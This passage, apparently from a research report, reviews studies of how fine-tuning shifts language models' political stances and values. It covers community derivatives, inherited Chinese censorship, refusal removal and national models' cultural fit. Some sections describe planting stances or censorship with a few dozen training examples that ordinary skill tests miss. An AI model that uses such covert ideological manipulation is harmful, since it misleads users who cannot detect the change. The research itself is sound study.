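To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference set in which the two answers disagree. They took requests on the 11 topics from the standard sets and had Qwen2.5-72B answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter and once as a strong opponent, which produced 9,453 pairs. They trained some models with the supportive answer marked as better and others with the opposing answer marked as better.

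The table shows the effect of DPO on two models first trained on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that DPO favoured.

| Topic | Llama 3 3B, towards support | Llama 3 3B, towards opposition | Qwen 3 4B, towards support | Qwen 3 4B, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
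| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |

These large changes support the case for dispersal. Two groups that started from the same Llama model and held opposite views of abortion could give their models opposite stances with fewer than 10,000 pairs. A teacher model could write the answers, since it can argue positions it doesn't take by default. The groups would still have to mark the pairs to favour their own side, because the standard datasets aren't marked that way.

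The choice of algorithm mattered too. On immigration, SimPO raised the Llama model's support by only 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the design of the algorithms. PPO, for instance, penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, which could account for much of the gap. PPO also doesn't always preserve a model's stances, since it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 in another of their training runs.

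The experiment does not show how far the changes generalize. The training pairs covered the same 11 topics as the test questions, so a model that learned to oppose immigration may not have changed its view of anything else. Bhatia and colleagues also classified the models' answers to direct questions but did not test whether the new stances affected practical advice.

The starting model also limited the results. Training against climate action raised the Llama model's opposition by 0.57 but the Qwen model's by only 0.08. The Qwen model's support fell by 0.37, but most of that shift was to neutrality. Both models had learned from the same conversations and pairs, so the difference probably comes from their base models.

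## Community fine-tunes and what they keep from the base model

Bhatia and colleagues set out to change their models' opinions, but most people who adapt models have other aims. The largest public collection of adapted models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models for anyone to download. The site grew to 13 million users in 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that users increasingly publish altered models instead of only downloading existing ones. The site now lists nearly 3 million public models, including many that handle images or speech.

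### Family trees

People who upload an altered model can record which model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models across five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from Granite 3.1, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies, whose parameters are rounded to take up less memory.

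Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes of the same parent model were more similar to each other than to the parent. If fine-tuners changed models in random directions, two fine-tunes would usually differ more from each other than from the parent, so fine-tuners tend to make similar changes.

Fine-tunes often lose languages. Large base models often list many, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English. Among models whose descriptions name any language, more than 75 per cent name English. Chinese comes second at 4.4 per cent, and Laufer and colleagues saw no comparable drift towards Chinese even as Chinese developers published more models. Some communities do adapt open models to their own languages, as LeCun hopes, but the overall trend on Hugging Face is towards English.

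Laufer and colleagues compared the tags and documentation on each model's page, which cover things like its licence, task and languages, so these findings don't measure the models' values. Two models with identical tags could give opposite answers about abortion. Siblings may also look alike because the same software generated their documentation, since about 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. And a fine-tuner who lists only English may not have tested the other languages.

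### Many adapters, few bases

According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models in its August 2026 report. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People were adding roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

Counts of derivatives depend heavily on how they are defined. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. In spring 2026, Quartz reported 113,000, or more than 200,000 including everything tagged Qwen.

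*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter definition of a derivative, leaving out copies repackaged for home computers and models with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11. At those shares, two new derivatives picked at random would come from the same family about half the time (0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49, before counting other families). Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the same pattern for 2025, when many more organisations released open models but fine-tuners concentrated on five of them.

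The most popular base model can change quickly, though. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives were built on European models, mainly Mistral's. Meta's Llama later took the lead, followed by Qwen. Whichever family leads, thousands of independent developers are adapting models that a handful of companies pretrained.

### What fine-tuners change

Many derivatives, such as the quantized copies of Granite, change only a model's format. Others add a skill. The American company Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot, according to Quartz. Fine-tuners also tend to stay within the parent model's existing capabilities. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found that only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models had become models that work with both images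 and text.

Some fine-tuners give a model a persona for role-play or fiction. Others remove refusals or try to change a model's moral or political outlook. In Parikh's One-Word Census, persona- and community-tuned models gave the most unusual answers, though much of that came from sampling more widely.

A change to a model's outlook can also spread further than its maker intended, because people adapt models that are already adaptations. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study, attributes 7 per cent of downloads to models at least two steps removed from an original. Someone who picks such a model for its programming skill may not know what earlier developers changed.

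### Political fine-tunes

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) trained two models to have opposite political leanings. Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on publications such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker and on books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on National Review, The American Conservative and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. The training data for both models also included political answers that GPT-3.5 generated on request.

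Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train RightWingGPT on 31,848 excerpts, or 6.8 million tokens. This is tiny compared with pretraining data, but the model shifted to right-leaning scores on all four political questionnaires Rozado used. Even a customer without access to the parameters could therefore change the model's politics.

*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for several positions on the left and right. After fine-tuning, the models' answers to economic and social questions differed clearly even when the prompt named no ideology, so the training had changed their defaults.

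Bhatia and colleagues left open whether a stance learned on one topic spreads to others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this spread in four models, all of which initially leaned left. It attributes the effect to neurons that are active across political topics rather than tied to a single one. A group trying to change only a model's stance on immigration might therefore change its stance on abortion too.

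Some of what these models learn may be more superficial than a political outlook. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) includes a test in which models chose between left and right as literal directions. The original model chose right 44.5 per cent of the time. Versions trained towards the political left chose it 36 to 38 per cent of the time, and versions trained towards the right 47 to 49 per cent. Literal directions have no political content, so the models had partly learned to favour the word "left" or "right". That preference could account for some of the political leaning measured by a questionnaire.

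Fine-tuning can also shift a model's political scores unintentionally. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tested models before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarization and classification. Average scores on the test's economic and social axes both differed significantly after fine-tuning. In Google's Gemma, fine-tuning on a classification task produced weak evidence of a shift in the social score when the text was neutral (p = 0.04) and very strong evidence when it was politically charged (p below 10⁻¹³). Researchers who measure the effect of a political fine-tune therefore need a comparison model trained on neutral text.

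These cases easily pass the second of the four tests of a real difference, since the questions divide people. On the first, agreement across several questionnaires is encouraging, but the Political Compass study found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how the prompt is worded. The third remains open because a questionnaire can't show whether RightWingGPT would give different advice to a woman considering leaving work to nurse her father. The fourth requires a comparison with people. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between two models, but it doesn't show that the gap is as wide as the one between conservative and progressive voters.

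### When a model stops refusing

Fine-tuners also publish versions of popular models that refuse far fewer requests, but removing refusals may not change a model's values. If an altered Llama rates the justifiability of abortion 7 out of 10 where the original declined to answer, the 7 may reflect a leaning already in the base model. In that case, removing refusals from ten copies of Llama would produce ten models with the same view of abortion.

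Refusals to help are harder to classify than refusals to discuss. Suppose a model used to refuse to write a letter that deceives an elderly relative and now writes it. If the model still calls the deception wrong when asked, its conduct has changed but not its stated judgment. If it now calls the deception acceptable, its values have changed too. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases, because the model writes the letter in both.

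Counting refusals can also miss most of a model's political slant. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. The team collected 10,030 English prompts on which R1 gave a censored answer, after discarding those that three American models flagged as unsafe. Only 2.7 per cent of the censored answers were outright refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, which R1 gave without its usual reasoning.

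A fine-tuner who removed only R1's refusals would therefore leave nearly all of its censored answers in place. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusal and framing separately for this reason. It counts even a fluent, apparently balanced answer as aligned with the state if the answer favours the official account over the documented record.

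### Freedom and love

Values can also pass from a base model to its derivatives through reward models, which developers usually make by training an existing language model on preference pairs. In principle, the people who labeled the pairs determine what the reward model favors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the underlying language model also affects this.

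One study examined ten leading open-weight reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Half of its 54 prompts were variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. Each model scored one-word answers from a list that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of concern. Agency covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

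The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models were judging the words and not just favouring familiar ones. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words did well with both groups, so the groups differed only in emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

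Results for a second word list, covering five moral foundations, were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher than Llama-based models did when asked for the best thing in the world, and lower when asked for the worst, which fits a real preference. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both questions, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both. A model that ranks a word higher as both the best and the worst thing may just be more likely to use that word.

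Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the split between agency and communion. They found it in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma assistants, and also in the versions that had been through pretraining only. To find which words separate two models most, they computed

s(w) = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma answers with word w and q is the probability that Llama does. The second bracket shows how much more Llama favours the word. It also has a meaning in preference optimization, where training a model with reward r and penalty strength β changes its probabilities so that ln q − ln p equals r/β plus a constant. The bracket therefore shows what one would have to reward in order to turn Gemma into Llama.

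The first part of the formula gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to produce. If Gemma answers "love" 60 per cent of the time and Llama 20 per cent, the score is 0.4 × ln(1/3), or −0.44. If Llama produces a nonsense word one time in a million, a thousand times more often than Gemma, the score is only about 0.000003.

Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. For the smallest Gemma and a similar-sized Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark.

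The ten reward models came from several developers, so differences in training could have contributed to the split. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. When they used about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended.

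They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and closed at roughly 100,000. That may not be enough with other methods. A different team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did. Training on the 77,000 pairs didn't narrow its distance from the other two at all, and it still differed from both after 100,000 pairs from the second dataset. Christian and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it involved only one Qwen model, but Qwen is now the model family that fine-tuners use most.

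These figures look hard to reconcile with Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, in which fewer than 10,000 pairs were enough to turn a model for or against abortion. This is probably because those pairs took opposite sides on abortion, while ordinary pairs seldom involve a choice between freedom and love and so do little to change the model's preference. A group that wrote pairs about that choice could probably change the preference with far fewer than 100,000.

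Base models differ, at least in emphasis, and having several companies pretrain them helps preserve that variety. But if a hundred groups adapt Llama with ordinary preference data, their models will tend to share Llama's leaning, even if the groups have little in common. The experimental results held up under rewording, but the experiments did not test concrete decisions or compare the models with people. Preferring "freedom" to "love" as a one-word answer is quite different from taking a side on assisted dying.

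### Chinese positions in Japanese models

Inherited political positions are easier to recognise than a leaning towards freedom. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Some of these models were registered in government-backed projects as "domestic base models". Ito and Takaguchi tested four Qwen derivatives from three of the companies, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama.

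The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to check whether models follow Chinese rules. Ito and Takaguchi asked the questions in Chinese and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

| Models | Answers that refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
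| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

The percentages alone are weak evidence of Chinese influence. Many of the questions are requests for help that any cautious developer might want a model to decline, such as help using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3 per cent of them, more than derivative C.

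*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses a design that would help here. It pairs 32 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects with Western parallels, for example matching the Tiananmen Square crackdown with the Kent State shootings. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the Western one, a difference that general caution can't explain.

The answers from derivatives C and D are more telling than their refusal rates. C answered that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Companies building products for Japanese customers are unlikely to have taught their models to say this. These judgments on disputed questions survived further training on Japanese text.

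Derivatives A and B show that such positions don't always survive. Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers themselves and confirmed that these two models had lost much of the political character. They couldn't say why, since all four models had received similar additional training in Japanese. Perhaps A and B started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had released without post-training, which hadn't yet learned to refuse. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't easily check this.

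### Positions that arrive through a teacher

A model can also acquire these positions by training on a Chinese model's answers. In January 2025 the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which it had trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. China Media Project, a research group, asked the model about Taiwan. The answer included a recommendation for "an open mind and respect for differing perspectives", followed by the statement that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory. The position could have come from R1's answers or from the model that Bespoke Labs started with.

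DeepSeek's smaller models suggest that a teacher model's political censorship often doesn't carry over to models trained on its output. The company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and none of the six censored more than 0.3 per cent. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest of the six refused requests on Taiwan, human rights and other Chinese political subjects. The paper's method searches for topics that a model refuses and doesn't estimate how often it refuses ordinary questions, which may explain part of the conflict.

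A model can learn to censor a topic from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers added, the model censored its responses to 82 per cent of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5 per cent, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, though less strongly.

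Qwen is also a Chinese model, which may have made it easier to teach R1's position on Taiwan. Even so, a developer who wanted only R1's reasoning could train that position into a model with a few dozen answers among thousands, and ordinary tests of the model's skills wouldn't reveal it.

### An attempt at removal

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

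R1 1776 gave no censored answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 English prompts. The researchers also found a way to get uncensored answers from the original R1 and had GPT-4.1 compare the two models' answers for accuracy. It preferred the original's answers 58 per cent of the time. R1 evidently contained the facts already, so much of what Perplexity changed was whether the model would state them.

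China Media Project's results were much less favourable. It found that the free version of R1 1776 handled most disputed subjects with more nuance in English but had hardly changed in Chinese. Asked in Chinese, the model still said that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 only in English, so both results could be right.

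Rager and colleagues found that quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, was another reason for the model's uneven behaviour. They tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters at its full 16-bit precision and in a copy quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the full-precision version refused.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had checked the full version but served customers the quantized one, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. China Media Project ran its test before then and may have used a quantized copy.

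Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which can undo fine-tuning because fine-tuning often changes each parameter only slightly. If training moves a parameter from 0.512 to 0.514, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.51 in both cases, and the change is lost. Volunteers make many of the quantized copies on Hugging Face, so when a community retrains a model to reflect its own values, the copies people download may partly return to the base model's values.

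## National and regional models

National models usually have more backing than community fine-tunes, such as public money, a large telecoms company or a state supercomputer. Their makers also tend to promise that the model will reflect the country, which could mean that it has fluency in the language, local knowledge or local values. Suppose a woman in Lucknow asks in Hindi whether her widowed father should move in with her. A fluent model would answer in natural Hindi. A model with local knowledge would also account for the Indian law that obliges adult children to support parents who can't support themselves. A model with local values would weigh her father's claims against her own plans roughly as people around her do.

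A model can become fluent in a language without changing how it weighs those claims, and only that change adds to value diversity. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews studies that gave models value surveys and reports that they repeatedly found answers resembling Western ones, even when the question was in another language.

### How countries build them

Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of a sovereign model, so they wrote one based on policy reports, interviews and government initiatives. They define it as a model that is developed by domestic institutions, trained on data that reflects the country's languages, culture and values, and presented by its makers as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. The definition doesn't require the country to do its own pretraining, and many national models start from a foreign model. The five models below are among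 those tested by Agarwal and colleagues, Chae and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *XL-SafetyBench*.

| Model | Country | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | India | Mistral 3.1 (France) |
| Typhoon | Thailand | Llama 3 (United States) |
| SEA-LION v4.5 | Singapore | Qwen (China) |
| Swallow | Japan | GPT-OSS (United States) |
| Sahabat-AI | Indonesia | Gemma 2 and Llama 3 (United States) |

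Other developers pretrain their own models. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) counts Jais-2 from the United Arab Emirates and the European Union's EuroLLM among these. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released another, Apertus, in September 2025.

South Korea is developing national AI models through a competition. The government launched the programme in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2026 it eliminated a start-up called Motif, which led to a dispute over how to measure ability. Motif objected that its model had scored 47 on a general index of ability, while those of the three surviving teams had scored between 31 and 37 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges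 national AI model project after elimination*).

Korean officials also defend the programme for reasons other than values. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, argued in a speech that Korea must keep building its own AI because the United States could again restrict exports of the best models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

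People also disagree about what counts as training from scratch. In January 2026 the Korean government dropped Naver from the competition because its entry used a ready-made image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer trained its model from scratch. For example, Agarwal and colleagues could say only that India's Krutrim-2 "seems" to be a model that a domestic company pretrained itself.

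### What they know about the country

Chae and colleagues took 100 to 227 questions per language from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. The scores measure knowledge much more than values. For example, one question is which of four festivals was not a major holiday in Korea's Joseon dynasty.

Two of the ten models were versions of Llama 3 8B, so comparing them with Meta's version gives an idea of what the local training added. Typhoon got 45.8 per cent of the Thai questions right and Llama 3 got 47.1. On the Norwegian questions, AI Sweden's Nordic model scored 61.4 per cent and Llama 3 scored 62.4. With so few questions, gaps of about one point could easily be chance. But the Nordic model scored 15 points lower than Llama 3 on the Korean questions and on the Chinese questions, which suggests that it lost knowledge of other countries without gaining any about Norway.

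Korean models did better. Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 72 per cent on the Korean questions, below GPT-4o but well above two other large models, Mistral-123B at 57 per cent and Qwen2-72B at 56. LG's Exaone led the small models with 45 per cent, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B at 43. Training mainly on Korean text seems to teach a model about Korea.

Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate anonymised answers from 1 to 5. For Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency and Llama 3 scored 1.0, but Llama 3 scored higher for fit with Thai norms, at 3.5 to Typhoon's 3.0. These scores are hard to interpret because Llama 3's language was rated unacceptable but its cultural fit fairly good, and most languages had only two or three raters. Still, the result shows how a model could become much more fluent without any visible gain in cultural fit. HyperCLOVA X had the best result for a national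 model. Its continuations of passages from a Korean novel scored 4.7 for cultural fit, while GPT-4o's scored 4.3.

A model may know a custom but fail to use that knowledge. Choi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. In each scenario, a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan that breaks a local taboo, such as writing name tags in red ink in South Korea. Ten leading models pointed out the problem in 49.9 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 83.2 per cent when the same taboos came up in short requests without a larger task.

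Most of the 27 local models detected fewer than 15 per cent of the problems in the longer scenarios, and several detected none. Many of them are small, which must explain some of the gap, but several large ones did poorly too. Even a major company's model could do poorly on problems from its own country. Mistral Large 3, from France, detected 11 per cent of the French problems and 32 per cent of the American ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 detected 58 per cent of the French ones.

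### A home-language advantage

The best evidence in favour of national models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested about 80 models in 13 languages. They suspected that models contain more knowledge about a country that is accessible in its own language than in English, but that their weaker proficiency in the local language hides this advantage. To separate local knowledge from proficiency, they asked questions about the local culture and general questions that need no local knowledge, both in English and in the local language.

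They assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where b is the question's difficulty and θ is the model's ability on that set of questions in that language. The quantity of interest is

knowledge gap = (θ_local − θ_English on cultural questions) − (θ_local − θ_English on general questions)

Krikri is a version of Llama adapted for Greek. On general questions, its ability was 0.44 lower in Greek than in English, so its Greek is weaker. On questions about Greece, its ability was 0.39 higher in Greek. The difference between these two results, the knowledge gap, is 0.83, which means that asking in Greek draws out knowledge about Greece that asking in English does not.

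The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98 per cent of model-language combinations, and was larger for models from the region. On questions about China, the ability of six Chinese models was on average 1.07 higher in Chinese than in English, compared with 0.28 for the other models. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time in English, an advantage of 1.07 means it answers correctly 81 per cent of the time in Chinese, and an advantage of 0.28 means 66 per cent. Emirati models had a similar lead in Arabic, and French models had a smaller one in French.

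All five models that developers had adapted from a foreign base answered cultural questions better in their own language than in English. For two Greek models and a Polish one, the knowledge gap was 0.32 to 0.44 above the average for general models in the same language, but for a Persian and an Arabic model it was 0.16 below that average. Adaptation had probably improved the Persian and Arabic models' command of the language more than their knowledge of the culture.

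These gaps compare a model's performance in the local language with its own performance in English, so a large gap doesn't mean that a Greek model knows more about Greece than GPT-5.4 does. A model could widen its gap by getting worse in English. Translation might also contribute, since a question about a Greek custom can lose a helpful word when translated into English, although native speakers checked the translations and removed poor ones. The questions again have correct answers, so they test knowledge rather than values. The result matters for values mainly because it suggests that conditional learning is very general. If models show more local knowledge in the local language, they may also show more local attitudes in it, and a test in English could miss them.

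### Six Indian models

Agarwal and colleagues tested values directly by comparing six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including GPT-4o and several of the models the Indian ones build on. Two of the four tasks concerned values and two concerned customs.

The first task placed each model on the World Values Survey's cultural map, using 100 answers to each of the ten questions. No model landed in India's quadrant, where people are both more traditional and less focused on self-expression. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but close to Western countries on self-expression, while Gajendra was close to India on self-expression but about as traditional as Western countries. When the questions were in English and named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States was.

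Among the Indian models, Sarvam-M came closest to the values of the people it was meant for, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it is based on, came even closer. Sarvam's changes had moved the model away from those values.

When told to answer as an average person in India, the global models moved about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian models moved only about 6 per cent closer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer to India, but only as a side effect of moving them towards the United States.

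The second task used the 94 poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of Indians and of Americans who chose them, averaging over different orders of the options. Their similarity score, Sim, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They then computed each model's lean:

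lean = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

The study scores each model's lean from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). In English, no model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M (by 22 per cent), Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards the United States, and the other three Indian models were close to neutral. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned towards India, by 7 and 4 per cent. These leans are small, but they are the clearest sign in the study of a regional model leaning towards local opinion.

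The separate similarities to each country, which Agarwal and colleagues give in an appendix, are kinder to the Indian models.

| Base and Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |

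All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their bases were. The average similarity between Indians and Americans on these questions was 0.48. Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2 scored lower than that, while the other four Indian models scored between 0.54 and 0.61. The claim that an American is a better stand-in for an Indian than any Indian model is therefore true on the map but not on these questions.

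But the similarity to American opinion also rose, which would be odd if the models had learned specifically Indian views. A more likely explanation for at least some of the rise is that their answers became less decided. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among those who answered, Indians were spread fairly evenly across the four options, while nearly two thirds of Americans chose "very bad". With base-2 logarithms, a model that always answers "very bad" has a similarity score of 0.23 with India and 0.54 with the United States. A model that picks among the four options at random scores 0.85 and 0.63, so it appears strongly Indian even though it has no view.

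Airavata and Gajendra came out neutral, possibly because they were unsure what to answer. Both did little better than guessing on the study's questions about etiquette.

Matching a country's public opinion may not always be a desirable goal for a national model. More than half of the Indian survey respondents said military rule would be somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent. Its developers might well prefer the model's answer to the one most respondents gave.

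Local training again brought the Indian models little or no benefit on customs. Every model, Indian or global, scored higher on American customs than on Indian customs. Three of the four Indian models in the table scored lower than their base models on factual questions about Indian culture, and the fourth, Aryabhatta, gained only about 3 points. The largest drop was on questions about whether a behaviour is acceptable in India. Sarvam-M answered 35 per cent of these correctly, compared with 61 per cent for its base, Mistral 3.1, and 33 per cent for guessing. For example, Sarvam-M answered that passing the salt with the left hand is acceptable, though many Indians consider it disrespectful, while Mistral 3.1 answered correctly.

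In one study, 115 Indians wrote short essays about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Essays written with Sarvam-M were barely more similar to the unaided ones than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559 on average). Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for a food or public figure, 92 per cent were not Indian. It suggested Diwali as a festival where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it also suggested that a participant celebrate India's Independence Day with a barbecue.

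In another version, Sarvam-M's instructions mentioned that the user was Indian. All its first suggestions then became Indian, but it still described them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Neither version tests moral judgment, but the change from pizza to an Indian dish is a good example of cosmetic variation, because the instruction changed what the model named but hardly changed how it wrote about India.

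### Values in four Asian countries

India is only one country, and six fairly small models can't represent all regional models. Yao and colleagues make a wider comparison with Re³Culture, a dataset they collected from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two value questionnaires. They also chose realistic dilemmas that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote an answer. They did all this twice, once giving their own views and once giving what they thought their community expected.

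What people in a country believed differed from what they thought their neighbours believed, so "local values" can mean either. People within each country also disagreed a lot. On the questionnaire about Schwartz's values, the average gap between demographic groups within a country was 0.306 points, compared with 0.354 between countries. A developer who wants to give a model Korean values therefore still has to choose which Koreans' values to use.

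Yao and colleagues then compared the human answers with those of general, regional and fine-tuned models. The general models included GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Kimi. The regional models were LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore. For the third kind, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on data about particular cultures. None of the three kinds came as close to a country's answers as a random sample of its people did. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture generally helped all three kinds on the questionnaires, but not consistently on the dilemmas.

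When the models answered as members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people believed themselves. The answers were also closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and in Singapore they were closer to those of the three largest ethnic groups than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. They varied less across demographic profiles than real people's answers did. A national model could therefore reproduce what people think their country values without representing what many of them believe.

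The comparison sets a somewhat unfair standard for the models. The random samples were drawn from the same participants as the full set, so a sample of 80 per cent was bound to resemble it. The default answers in the analysis also came from English questions, but a Japanese user of LLM-jp would normally write in Japanese, which might bring out different attitudes. Agarwal and colleagues' main results have the same weakness, although using Hindi versions changed the results little.

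### Why local values fail to arrive

Some earlier research is more encouraging about local training. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites two studies in which training on text in a culture's main language made a model's responses fit that culture better. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which models answered World Values Survey questions in Arabic and English. Their answers were closer to a population's when they had suitable pretraining and the questions were in that population's main language. These results are consistent with conditional learning and suggest that the Indian models' problems come from how their developers trained them.

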